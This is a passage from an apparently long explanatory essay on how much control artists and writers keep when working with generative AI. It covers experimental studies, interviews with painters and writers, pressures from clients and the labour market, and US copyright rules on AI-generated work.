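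Mixing people with AI has worked better in at least one setting. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of humans and AI agents performed best on a task that involved guessing an answer, and their guesses stayed highly diverse. Groups of different AI systems reproduced only some of the benefit. The mixed groups differ from thousands of writers who each consult a chatbot alone, because the humans and agents changed their strategies in response to each other.

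AI may affect people's ideas even after they stop using it. The researchers PsyPost interviewed found signs that people's ideas remained more uniform in later activities, but they called the evidence preliminary. If this holds up, a novelist who uses AI only to find ideas for one book might carry some of the AI's patterns into the next.

Homogenisation is stronger in some kinds of work than in others. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares four studies, including those of Hosanagar and Ahn and of Doshi and Hauser. In all four, work was more similar when AI was more involved, slightly so for Doshi and Hauser's stories and markedly so for proposals about reusing materials. In a caption-writing contest, work became more alike when AI either generated the ideas or chose among them, and most alike when it did both. So a person who lets AI choose gives up some variety, even if all the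 ideas are her own.

### Does human input still improve the work?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, but 0.64 better than people alone, according to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*.

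Working with AI therefore usually improved people's results, but the combination often did no better than the AI alone. If both averages describe roughly the same experiments, the better of the person or the AI working alone was nearly 0.9 standard deviations ahead of people alone, so the AI must often have been the stronger partner. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most researchers had had much time to study ChatGPT, so the overall average is a poor guide to writing with current models. Combinations did better in creative tasks than in decision tasks, but those gains also reflect much older systems.

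Hosanagar and Ahn had no group in which ChatGPT 3.5 wrote entirely alone, but the Human Confirmation group came close. The gap between that group and the Copilot group suggests that students' ideas and corrections helped when the model was ChatGPT 3.5. Hosanagar and Ahn leave newer models to future work. They expect better models to change the quality and time results, but think the differences in satisfaction will last longer because people like to make their own decisions.

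They also think model improvements will affect the differences between the arrangements less than the overall gains. This is a reasonable hope for satisfaction and variety, but it is doubtful for quality. Approving drafts lowers quality only if the student could have improved on what the program wrote. A student who would have caught a confused ending from ChatGPT 3.5 may have nothing to add to a much better model's ending, and a poor suggestion could make it worse.

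The experiments with newer models do not settle the matter. Jo and Raghavan found that GPT-5 mini improved the technical quality of people's stories, but did not compare those stories with any the model had written alone. Dong and Yakura had models write metaphors alone, but their human raters judged only the metaphors from the human groups. In the experiment on car features, GPT-4.1 rewrote some people's ideas, but nobody tested what the model would have proposed without an idea to start from.

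These experiments therefore don't test whether a person's contribution still makes a story better than what a strong 2026 model would write alone. Singla and colleagues also note that benchmarks mostly measure how creative a model is by itself, and that it is unclear whether improving the model would improve what people make with it. A useful experiment would have readers compare stories that a current model wrote alone with stories in which a person chose the idea, revised the prose or did both. Each reader would need to see several stories from the same group, because a reader who saw only one could not tell whether the others had the same twist.

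## Why keep a human in control if the output is already good?

A writer who cares only about the finished story has no reason to keep a step that a program does better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers to choose between passages by trained writers and passages by AI, and readers often chose the AI's. If that result holds, human control needs a justification other than quality.

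### Readers who preferred the AI

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and picked the better written one. The writers never judged their own work.

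When the models had only the instructions, the trained writers preferred the human passages in 82.7 per cent of pairs, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up that reports the same experiment with 131 general readers. The general readers already slightly preferred the AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After this, the trained writers preferred the AI passages in 62 per cent of pairs and the general readers in 69 per cent. Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length, though the $81 covers only raw text that somebody would still have to shape into a novel.

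The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers had to imitate the author's voice from 20 excerpts. The researchers based the instructions for each passage on one the author had really written, so neither the writers nor the models had to decide what happened in it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can take over the wording of a short passage to most readers' satisfaction, but it provides no evidence about who should decide what the passage is about.

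Short passages may also make AI writing seem better than it is. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54 per cent of the more than 86,000 people who took a blind *New York Times* quiz preferred the AI's passages. But according to FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026), such passages don't require sustained coherence, and longer ones would probably favour human writers "for now".

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested longer texts. They gave 15 avid readers roughly the first 8,000 words of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, both in the published English translation and in a version by AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Readers wanted to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a margin that chance could explain. A day later they compared the same texts in chunks of about 300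 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases, so the human advantage was clearer when they read short passages closely. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book. But the readers could not reliably tell which version was which, and translators, like the writers imitating Han Kang, work from a story that already exists.

The argument that human control produces better prose would need checking again with every new model, unlike the arguments about audiences, meaning, achievement, ownership and skill.

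### What changes when readers know

People rate the same work lower when they think AI made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans found this in 16 experiments, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which 27,491 people read creative writing by ChatGPT. Ratings fell by 6.2 per cent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. People found the writing less authentic and enjoyed it less. Making the AI seem more human did not reliably help, and neither did presenting the text as a collaboration. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as made by AI.

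In *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions*, Micalizzi combined interviews and an experiment with a survey of a representative sample. Participants judged sounds and images made by people and by AI. They often found the AI's work technically proficient and convincing, but rarely called it fully creative or treated it as the work of an author. Micalizzi attributes this to a belief that AI lacks what creativity needs, which is intention, emotion and the experience of living in a particular place.

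It is less clear that people act on this belief. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first half of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers knew this, and the others assumed Brown had written it. Those who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. The researchers also asked what readers would give to finish the story, either from a 50-cent bonus or in minutes of typing, and the two groups offered almost exactly the same. Even among the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, knowing that GPT-4 wrote the story made no significant difference to the offers.

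These readers were already partway through the story and were risking pennies in private, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have bought the book. Still, audience opinion is a weak reason for human control. Raj and colleagues found the penalty for text written with AI's help as well as for text written by AI, so a novelist who controls every decision but admits to some help may face it too. Someone who cares only about sales would be sensible not to mention the AI.

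### Meaning and intention

In Abel and Johnson's study, 81 per cent of the people who said they valued human writing more chose "more meaningful" as a reason. A serious argument supports that answer. A reader who wonders why the ferry pilot hides the list of drowned passengers assumes that somebody had a reason for it. If the program included the secrecy because stories like this one usually contain a secret, nobody had a reason. The reader can still interpret the scene, but learns nothing about another person's mind.

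This argument still holds if the writer didn't invent the secret. If the program offered five possibilities and she picked the secrecy because her story was about shame, it expresses something she meant. Controlling the aim and using real judgement about what to keep is enough to give the plot a meaning. It is harder to give the wording a meaning this way. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* cites research in which academic writers cared most about owning the ideas in a text, while creative writers cared most about its form and language. A novelist whose meaning lies in the rhythm of the sentences has to control the sentences, but an illustrator whose joke depends on the caption can probably let a program shade the background.

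Some of the trained writers in the imitation experiment came to a similar view, but it could have been a way to console themselves. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after revealing that they had preferred AI passages. One was "pretty horrified", several lost confidence in their own taste, and writers began to see the purpose of writing in process and intention instead of quality. The 19 professionals in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had no such disappointment. They wrote short passages with GPT-4, using one version tuned to their own style and one that was not, and they too placed authenticity mainly in the experience of making the work. The 30 keen readers surveyed in the same study worried much less. They couldn't pick out the AI-assisted passages and liked the idea of writers experimenting.

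The artist Grégory Chatonsky rejects dividing a work into a human part and a machine part. In *Anthropotechnological heteronomy*, Chatonsky describes being asked repeatedly how much of the novel *Internes* came from the machine, and calls the idea of authorship behind the question narrow and obsolete. This is a fair objection to assigning percentages, but a weaker one to the argument from intention, since Chatonsky chose to make a novel this way and had reasons that a reader can ask about.

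### Achievement and responsibility

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that automation can cause a loss even when its output is good, because there may be no person who can claim the result as an achievement. They model this on the better-known "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. However valuable a result is, it counts as a person's achievement only if their own effort and ability helped to bring it about, so winning a lottery is not an achievement.

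On this view, a person who types the premise of the ferry story and accepts the result has a story but has achieved very little. Better models make the problem worse, because the person's corrections matter less. Unlike most arguments for human control, this one gets stronger as the output improves.

The obvious objection is that achievement can lie in a different part of the work, as it does for photographers and film directors. Paul Freeman spent months expanding small images, segment by segment, with software he had a chatbot write, and that looks like an achievement too. So under this argument, a person must make a demanding contribution somewhere, though not at any particular stage, and it must make the work better. Someone who insists on rewriting every sentence of a good draft and spoils it has made an effort but achieved little.

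Responsibility is a more definite reason for human control at the end of the process. Suppose the ferry story describes a real company's ships as death traps. "The program wrote that part" is a poor excuse from the person who published it, because she could have read the passage and cut it. To answer for the story, she doesn't need to have typed it, but she does need to understand everything in it and be able to change or withhold it. A careful final reading is enough for a 1,000-word story, but it may not be for a 300-page novel that a program drafted in an afternoon, since someone who reads only the finished draft will miss things she would have noticed as it grew. A person who wants only the final say may therefore have to get involved earlier to use it well.

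### The feeling that a work is one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, tested how this feeling depends on control. Thirty people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a GPT-3 draft, picked one of three drafts, and received one with no say in the text. The more influence they had over the text, the more it felt like theirs. But when they uploaded the cards to a website with an author's name, they often left the AI out, even when they did not feel they owned the text. A second study, with 96 people, found the same. An author's name is therefore poor evidence of how much that person did, or even of how much they think they did.

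Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave writers far more control and still found a loss of ownership. Their editor offered help only on request, one sentence at a time, and writers could ignore or alter every suggestion. The 176 participants wrote an email alone, a proposal with the suggestions and a cover letter with the same kind of help from "Emma", a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, ownership was about 1.0 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the letter than for the email, although the work felt easier with help. Some of the drop may come from differences between the tasks, since people might feel closer to their own emails than to business proposals, with or without help.

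The comparison between groups is cleaner. For half the participants, the suggestions imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This restored about 0.43 points of ownership, even though it also led them to take about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Draxler and colleagues found no such benefit from personalisation, so the effect may depend on the task or the model. If the effect is real, a company could sell the feeling of authorship by copying a customer's voice, without giving the customer any more control.

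*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites evidence that the ratio of human to AI text affects people's sense of ownership, and tries to increase ownership by getting people to write longer prompts. The kind of writing also seems to matter. In a study cited by *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), people felt less ownership of AI-generated creative writing than of technical text.

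A sense of ownership is therefore a reason to give people control over the drafting as well as the idea, but only if they want that feeling. A poet usually does, while a copywriter with six product descriptions due by lunch may not.

### Skill and motivation

People who hand over a step also stop practising it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,100 people, one using tasks that call for many different ideas and the other using puzzles with a single answer. Some participants got answers from a language model, some got coaching from it and some worked alone, and then everyone did a final round without help. The AI could improve results while it was available, but in the final round those who had worked alone generally did better.

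*Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. AI improved work such as drafting emails and brainstorming, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which people did alone. Those who had just worked with AI also found that next task more boring and less motivating in itself.

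*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), the study that drew the most attention, is much weaker evidence. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had just written. Only 18 people came back for the last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without tools used it. People who do less of the writing can also be expected to show less brain activity, so the result doesn't show that they had lost the ability to do more.

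None of these experiments followed working artists for years, and most participants had no particular wish to become better writers. The experiments show that help from AI often fails to teach, but not that experienced novelists forget how to write. The worry is most pressing for students, because an art student who has a program draw all the hands will graduate without learning to draw them.

Maintaining a skill is the best reason to keep control over every step, but it doesn't apply to every work. A writer can draft one story by hand for practice and let a program draft the next. Some skills also aren't worth keeping, as most photographers who gave up mixing chemicals would agree. Other people keep a step because they enjoy it. Someone who plays the piano for pleasure may already own better recordings, and improvements in AI music don't give them a reason to stop.

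People who want to keep only the aim and the final judgement may find that judging well depends on having done the writing. In the imitation experiment, the trained writers agreed with one another moderately well about which passage was better, while the general readers hardly agreed at all. The writers' agreement may only reflect a shared taste taught by creative-writing programmes. But if practice at writing is what lets people see when fluent writing says little, someone who gives up drafting could slowly become worse at choosing between drafts.

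### Chance, assistants and people who need the help

Artists gave up control long before AI. John Cage composed *Music of Changes* in 1951 by tossing coins and looking up the results in charts based on the I Ching. Assistants in Peter Paul Rubens's workshop painted large parts of his pictures. The philosopher Jim Gabaret makes the same point about literature in *C'était ça ou ne pas créer ?* (2026), an essay on the French controversy over Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. Some people suspected that Orélien had used generative AI, which Orélien denied. Gabaret argues that writers have always borrowed from other texts and used impersonal formal methods, often without saying so, and that the idea of the artist as author developed only slowly from the Renaissance on. He wants readers to judge uses of AI case by case, since correcting spelling, brainstorming and generating whole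 chapters are different acts.

These precedents show that an artist doesn't have to control every step, but they give much less support to handing over the aim as well. Cage designed the procedure, and his aim was for the result to escape his taste. Rubens supplied the designs and often finished the important parts. Both also had the skills they chose not to use. The comparison with chance also fails because a language model tends to pull many people's work in the same direction, which coin tosses don't do. Rubens's assistants, including Anthony van Dyck, were learning a trade, and nobody in the studio gets that training when a program does the work.

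A harder objection is that some people cannot make the work without AI. Draxler and colleagues note that predictive text entry began partly as an aid for people with cognitive or motor impairments. Someone who selects letters with eye movements might need a program to propose whole sentences in order to finish a novel. A rule that authors must write every word would exclude that person. It would also confuse typing with control, since a writer can control the text by rejecting proposed sentences until one says what they want.

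The case is different for a person who has no impairment but has never learned to draw. A generator gives them a picture they could not have made, and they may love it. By most of the arguments above, they have not achieved much. That is a reason not to call themselves a painter, and perhaps to take a drawing class, but it is hardly a reason to go without the picture.

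## What do working artists and writers keep for themselves?

Most arguments for keeping control assume that people are free to decide how much to keep. A painter with clients and deadlines is less free than a volunteer in an experiment, and what she wants to keep may change over the years. Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show these constraints or changes, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

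### Seventeen painters over five years

In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters once a year from 2021 to 2025. They recruited the painters through social media and used the same guide for each 60- to 90-minute interview. Eleven of the painters were professionals at game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Thirteen took part in all five years, and 14 took part in the last.

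In 2021, generative AI mostly meant avatar generators and photo-retouching features, and one painter treated it as a toy. By 2022, AI pictures had spread across the forums and social media the painters used, and many painters turned against the pictures, calling them "garbage" and "worthless collages". One painter said she drew forests from places she had been, whereas AI worked out what a forest "statistically looks like". A hobbyist asked what her signature meant if people could no longer tell her work from AI's. A professional illustrator thought AI trained on her drawings was stealing her future work.

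Between 2022 and 2024, several of the painters began using AI for references, colour schemes, backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts to show clients, while still choosing, correcting and delivering the pictures themselves. Professionals tended to give it more of the work because they had deadlines. One man had felt cornered in 2022 when his colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat. By 2024, he said AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days. He still believed his own work looked better, "but that doesn't matter".

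Meng and colleagues use "agency partitioning" to mean deciding, for each part of the work, whether the person or the AI does it, who answers for it and who can claim it. A painter might let AI fill in a background but still claim the picture as hers and take responsibility for any mistakes in it. When she later changes this arrangement, she is "repartitioning". The term describes her use of AI more precisely than tool, co-worker or soundboard, because she can use AI in several of these ways on one picture and keep it out of the other parts.

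By 2025, some painters had decided which parts of their work to do without AI. The hobbyist who had worried about her signature always drew the sketch by hand. AI then added the base colours, and she corrected whatever looked wrong before doing the last pass and all the details herself. She said this was the only way the drawing still felt like hers. She had handed over colouring because she always got stuck there, so she will probably not get better at it.

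A professional painter let AI help with backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layout, but never with a character's face. She said that "the face is where everything lives", and that if AI designed it, she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work". Students in the approve-only group of Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment made a similar complaint. The painter kept the face for herself because it carried the character's personality. Counting choices, as Chiang does, does not measure that, and would give her little credit for the face if it covered only a small part of the canvas.

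Others found no such arrangement. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported shrinking salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. Six were tired of AI pictures that all looked polished and monotonous. A design student who had called AI images "visual gibberish" in 2022 later went through his skills, from composition to visual storytelling, and was no longer sure what he contributed. He said he wasn't even angry, but didn't know where he fitted in.

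Arguments among the painters also affected what they were willing to delegate. Four of the 14 said their communities were split between people who rejected AI and people who embraced it. One painter had muted three or four group chats because she was tired of both sides.

The painters were volunteers from an industry that produces art for mobile games, online novels and web comics at great speed, so painters elsewhere may have had more time to decide. Answering the same questions every year may also have encouraged the volunteers to describe their lives in terms of change. But Meng and colleagues have what each painter said in 2022, so they do not have to rely on the painters' memories of that year three years later.

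### Writers, freelancers and students

Writers who resist AI describe a similar wish to protect part of their work. *AI Rivalry as a Craft* (Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 writing professionals from March to June 2024. The participants averaged 17 years' experience, and all had been familiar with generative AI for at least a year. The varied sample included a paralegal and a screenwriter.

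The writers who resisted AI tried to make their human labour visible to clients and readers. Some looked for niches where people wanted human work. Varanasi and colleagues call this "AI rivalry" because the writers competed with AI much as professionals compete with each other. One screenwriter loved the tasks that AI would have taken over and said, "The only way I can stay relevant is by opposing these tools my way."

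The writers who embraced AI mostly gave it tedious work, but some also gave it difficult and essential tasks. These writers relied less on other people and took on the new work of managing the AI, which their clients did not see. Varanasi and colleagues conclude that resisting AI changed both how writers worked and how they saw themselves, while embracing it changed only how they worked. This may depend on timing, since someone who had managed AI for one year in 2024 might see themselves quite differently after five.

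A system's features also affect how much control professionals feel they have. For *Tools or teammates?*, Sun, Fernandez Cruz and Kim (2025) interviewed 18 creative professionals, who felt more in control when the AI seemed adaptable and creative and could work at scale, and less when they could not customise it, predict it or give it proper feedback. Their views also depended on whether they saw it as a simple tool or a partner, and on their own theories of how it worked. The musicians who co-designed a composing tool similarly valued being surprised by a system whose settings they controlled.

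Freelancers who wanted AI on their teams did not want it in charge, according to *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026). The study drew on seven online workshops in spring 2024 with 27 people from the freelancing platform Upwork, followed by three months of discussion on Slack. Only seven of the 27 were designers, writers or editors. The others included programmers, project managers and virtual assistants.

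The freelancers proposed what Imteyaz and colleagues call "auxiliary AI", which supports a human team without leading it. One imagined ChatGPT as a "fourth player" that produces figures in the background while three people talk. Others worried that the AI would raise a new topic and distract the group from its goal, and they wanted a human coordinator to prevent this. In Issak and colleagues' terms, the freelancers would give the AI some initiative but no authority.

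One freelancer also gave a commercial reason not to write proposals with ChatGPT. Some clients on Upwork ask applicants not to, and he thought clients could recognise such proposals at a glance. The workshops may have made the freelancers more critical than usual, since each session began with a question about what was wrong with current tools.

Architecture students saw a wider range of possible relationships with AI. In *AI as creative partner*, Dreyer, McTeague and Thoring (2026) interviewed 19 students on a course about imagining future designs with generative AI, and identified 18 roles for the humans and the AI, which varied with the program. This range suggests that "tool" and "co-worker" cover a lot of different behaviour, although students on such a course were probably more willing to experiment than an architect with a building to finish.

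### What people say and what they do

Interviews are a good way to learn why people keep certain tasks for themselves. Nobody could have guessed from the finished picture that the painter had drawn the face herself, or why that mattered to her. But interviews with 17 or 25 volunteers cannot show how common a reason is, or whether the volunteers keep to their own rules when they are tired and on deadline.

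*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (December 2025) reports on interviews with 1,250 professionals, conducted by an AI system that Anthropic built on its model Claude. All 125 people in creative work wanted to stay in control of what they made, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas. A musician admitted that a plug-in had most of the control.

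Anthropic sells the product, and people may be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them. That makes these admissions more believable, since they flatter neither the product nor the speaker. They also suggest that other interview studies overstate how much control people keep.

Surveys reach more people but with cruder questions. Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 people in the US, UK and Japan, found that people used AI as much or more on the tasks they rated as more creative, so they did not seem to be keeping those tasks for themselves. About 83 per cent used it for brainstorming, for example. Respondents used it less for physical production, working directly with colleagues and dealing with clients.

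Adobe sells AI tools and benefits from this conclusion, but the conclusion contradicts the interviews less than it seems to. A survey question about "design" cannot identify a painter who uses AI for everything except the face. Someone who asks AI for twenty ideas and rejects them all also counts as a user. One creative director, quoted in Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026), has his team brainstorm first and then gives the client's brief to an AI. If the AI produces any of the team's ideas, they start over. A survey would record this as AI-assisted brainstorming, although the team uses AI only to find out which ideas to avoid.

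Most people who brainstorm with AI probably don't use it this way. In the experiments on stories and metaphors, taking ideas from AI helped make people's work more alike. So professionals who brainstorm with AI but keep the finishing touches for themselves may be protecting what makes a work feel like theirs more than what makes it different from other people's.

The evidence on age and experience is also inconsistent. Tsao, Liang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 57 papers in *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries* and concluded that newcomers were enthusiastic about AI while senior people were sceptical. In Adobe's survey, professionals with six to nine years' experience were the most enthusiastic about AI, and 47 per cent of them used it daily, compared with 18 per cent of those with one or two years. The review only covers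 papers up to March 2025, and newcomers may have become gloomier since then. However, Adobe's other report found that people still training for creative jobs see AI as their way in. Most of them are switching from other careers, so they differ from 22-year-old illustrators in their first jobs.

### Who draws the line

In several studies, people mostly used AI early in a project and kept it out of the final product. Tsao and colleagues found this in every field they reviewed. Clients often impose this limit, so the pattern may not reflect a principle that artists share. An art director told Adobe that her team could use AI to mock up an advertisement but not to generate people in the final version, because the client's rules forbade it. An interviewer who asked only what she did by hand might mistake that rule for a personal conviction.

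Clients also push artists toward using AI. In the same Adobe study, a film director described having two or three days to prepare pitches, and others said deadlines had shrunk from weeks to days. One of the Chinese painters noticed in 2024 that a client asked whether her team used AI for concept sketches as if this were already standard, while her colleagues were still debating whether to use it.

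Short deadlines can determine how someone uses AI, even without an explicit order. One illustrator in the painters study rejected AI on ethical grounds in 2022 but was using it for backgrounds by 2024. Before AI, one concept drawing a week was considered fast at her company. In 2025, she could produce three or four a day. Her pay was about the same, but clients asked for more options and more rounds of revision because she was "fast anyway".

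At that speed, an eight-hour day leaves two to three hours for each drawing, where she might once have had a working week. She can still paint a face by hand in that time, but she cannot use AI as a soundboard, because she would have to draw everything herself and the comments would take time too. If she works five days a week and her income has not changed, each drawing earns her a fifteenth to a twentieth of what it once did. Once clients expect this pace, a painter who prefers the old way has to turn down the work or do it at a loss.

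A game artist in the same study was confident in 2022 that AI could not achieve the mood and narrative consistency his studio relied on. After he left, he said he finally "understood the math": AI produced in three minutes what had taken him a month, and employers who made that calculation cut salaries first. He had earned about 7,000 yuan, and he knew people who were now being offered half that and still had to use AI to make up the difference.

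Most creative workers don't seem to earn more by working faster. Envato, a company that sells creative assets and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 of them and found that 58 per cent used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial benefit (May, 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). More than half did not tell their clients they used it. Keeping quiet could in principle let them keep the time they saved, but clients can see how quickly the work arrives and adjust what they pay.

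UK illustrators describe more direct losses. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that almost half had lost work to generative AI, according to research by their trade body, the Association of Illustrators. The association also found tighter budgets, changing briefs and pressure on how illustrators work. Changes to the brief matter most for control, because an illustrator can keep every commission and still have less to decide. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) gives an example from a film about a survey of US arts graduates. A client gave an artist an AI-generated picture and asked her to recreate it in her own style, so she worked from a composition that someone else had prompted.

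The US has lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year, according to Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*. Politano thinks it is extremely difficult to prove how much of this loss AI caused, partly because media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of it. Adobe, however, reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026. But Adobe took the two figures from different sources after the job site Indeed changed its policy, so some of the rise may come from the change of source.

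Contracts require some creative workers to surrender their data in ways that could displace or devalue them, according to Abigail Gilbert, co-director of the Institute for the Future of Work, who is quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. Under such a contract, an illustrator who refuses to use AI could still help train a system that imitates her. Unionised screenwriters can invoke their union's contract when a studio asks too much, but freelance illustrators usually negotiate alone.

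### The reverse centaur

In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture from December 2025, the science-fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls a person who does this kind of work a "reverse centaur". In discussions of automation, a "centaur" is a person who uses a machine's help, like a human head on a horse's strong body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head, and the person is the body that does whatever the machine cannot. One of his examples is an Amazon delivery driver, whom the company needs because the van cannot carry a parcel to the door. Cameras in the van watch the driver's eyes and mouth and mark down forbidden behaviour.

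Doctorow also explains why an employer might turn a skilled job into this. A hospital could buy AI as a second opinion for its radiologists, who would recheck any X-ray on which they and the AI disagreed. Care would improve but cost more. The hospital saves money only if it dismisses most of the radiologists and has the rest approve the AI's readings at high speed. Those who remain also take the blame for any tumour the AI misses, which Doctorow considers a large part of their job. The equivalent in publishing would be one editor who signs off twenty AI-written books a month and takes the blame when one contains plagiarised passages.

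The painter who never let AI draw the face was afraid of becoming this kind of approver. The illustrator who makes three or four drawings a day is a less clear case, because she still directs the program and her clients set the pace. Doctorow could reply that machines never arrange anybody's work, and that whoever buys a machine decides whom it serves. The case of the hobbyist with the four-step method supports this. She uses the same kind of software, but nobody is waiting for her pictures, so she can decide when to use the AI and take as long as she likes to fix its output. A useful test is whether a worker can discard the AI's draft and start again without losing money.

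Doctorow argues, in part, that AI usually cannot do the jobs it replaces and that salespeople persuade employers it can. This point was stronger against the models of a few years ago, since many readers in blind comparisons now prefer AI's short passages to those of trained writers. But the person who has to approve a better model's drafts still takes the blame for any errors she misses.

Some people like managing AI, and the writers who embraced it in Varanasi and colleagues' study chose to do so. Directing a machine instead of writing is not enough to make Doctorow's label fit them. It would begin to fit if their employers used the time they saved to double their workload.

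### Who can afford the risk?

The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed over 2,000 US arts and design graduates in late 2025 and published a film about the results in June 2026. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports that 90 per cent were sceptical of generative AI but 52 per cent already used it professionally, so at least 42 per cent were both sceptics and users. The survey does not show how many of these felt they had no choice, since someone can dislike how companies train AI and still be glad of its help with a tedious background.

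The film suggests that people are more likely to adopt AI if they can "afford the risk". Joanna Woronkowicz and her colleagues on the project want researchers to ask "who has the time, trust, training, and work conditions to make AI useful?" A creative director in the film works for an advertising agency that employs someone to keep up with AI and teach other staff. A freelancer has to learn it in unpaid hours, and if an experiment goes wrong, she may lose the client. In Adobe's job data for April 2026, 18 per cent of creative job postings from medium-sized and large companies required AI skills, compared with 8 per cent from sole traders and small businesses.

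These conditions also affect what kind of control people have when they do use AI. With time and training, a designer can learn to correct an image layer by layer or run several versions and discard them. Someone with an hour before the deadline will probably take the first acceptable result.

Refusing AI is also risky. The resisting writers in Varanasi and colleagues' study tried to sell their human labour to clients who would value it, and the study's participants had had an average of 17 years to find such clients. In the graduates' film, somebody told an artist who had doubts about generative AI to "get over it". A recent graduate who needs the commission may have to take that advice, which an artist with a waiting list can ignore.

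## How much human control do copyright law and industry rules demand?

An artist who uses AI may want to own the result, sell it to a studio or enter it for a prize. Copyright offices, unions and award bodies have rules about how much of a work must come from a person. They ask what the artist contributed, and sometimes how she can prove it, regardless of whether she thinks of the AI as a tool, a co-worker or a soundboard.

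### Why prompts are not enough in the United States

US copyright protects a human author's original expression, but not ideas. Anyone may reuse the premise of the ferry story, but nobody may copy another writer's sentences. A work needs only a little creativity to qualify, but the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that hard work alone, or "sweat of the brow," is not enough.

In 1884, the Supreme Court ruled that a photograph had an author because the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. A company accused of copying the photograph had argued that it had no author because a camera had made it.

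The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over generative AI's output to count as its authors. It compares a prompter to someone who commissions a work. In one case it relies on, an organisation gave a sculptor detailed suggestions and directions, which a federal appeals court treated as mere ideas. In another, someone had a printer rescale and print a set of maps to exact instructions, and the court held that this person was the author because the printer had added nothing of substance. A prompter could be an author on the same basis only if the program's part were equally mechanical.

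To show that a prompt alone does not give the user enough control, the US Copyright Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt and added an incongruous human hand holding the newspaper. It also filled in the breed, pose and facial expression, which the prompt did not specify. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. The missing wood and the stray hand matter less now that generators follow instructions better. The breed and pose are stronger evidence, because even a program that follows every instruction has to fill in whatever the user leaves out.

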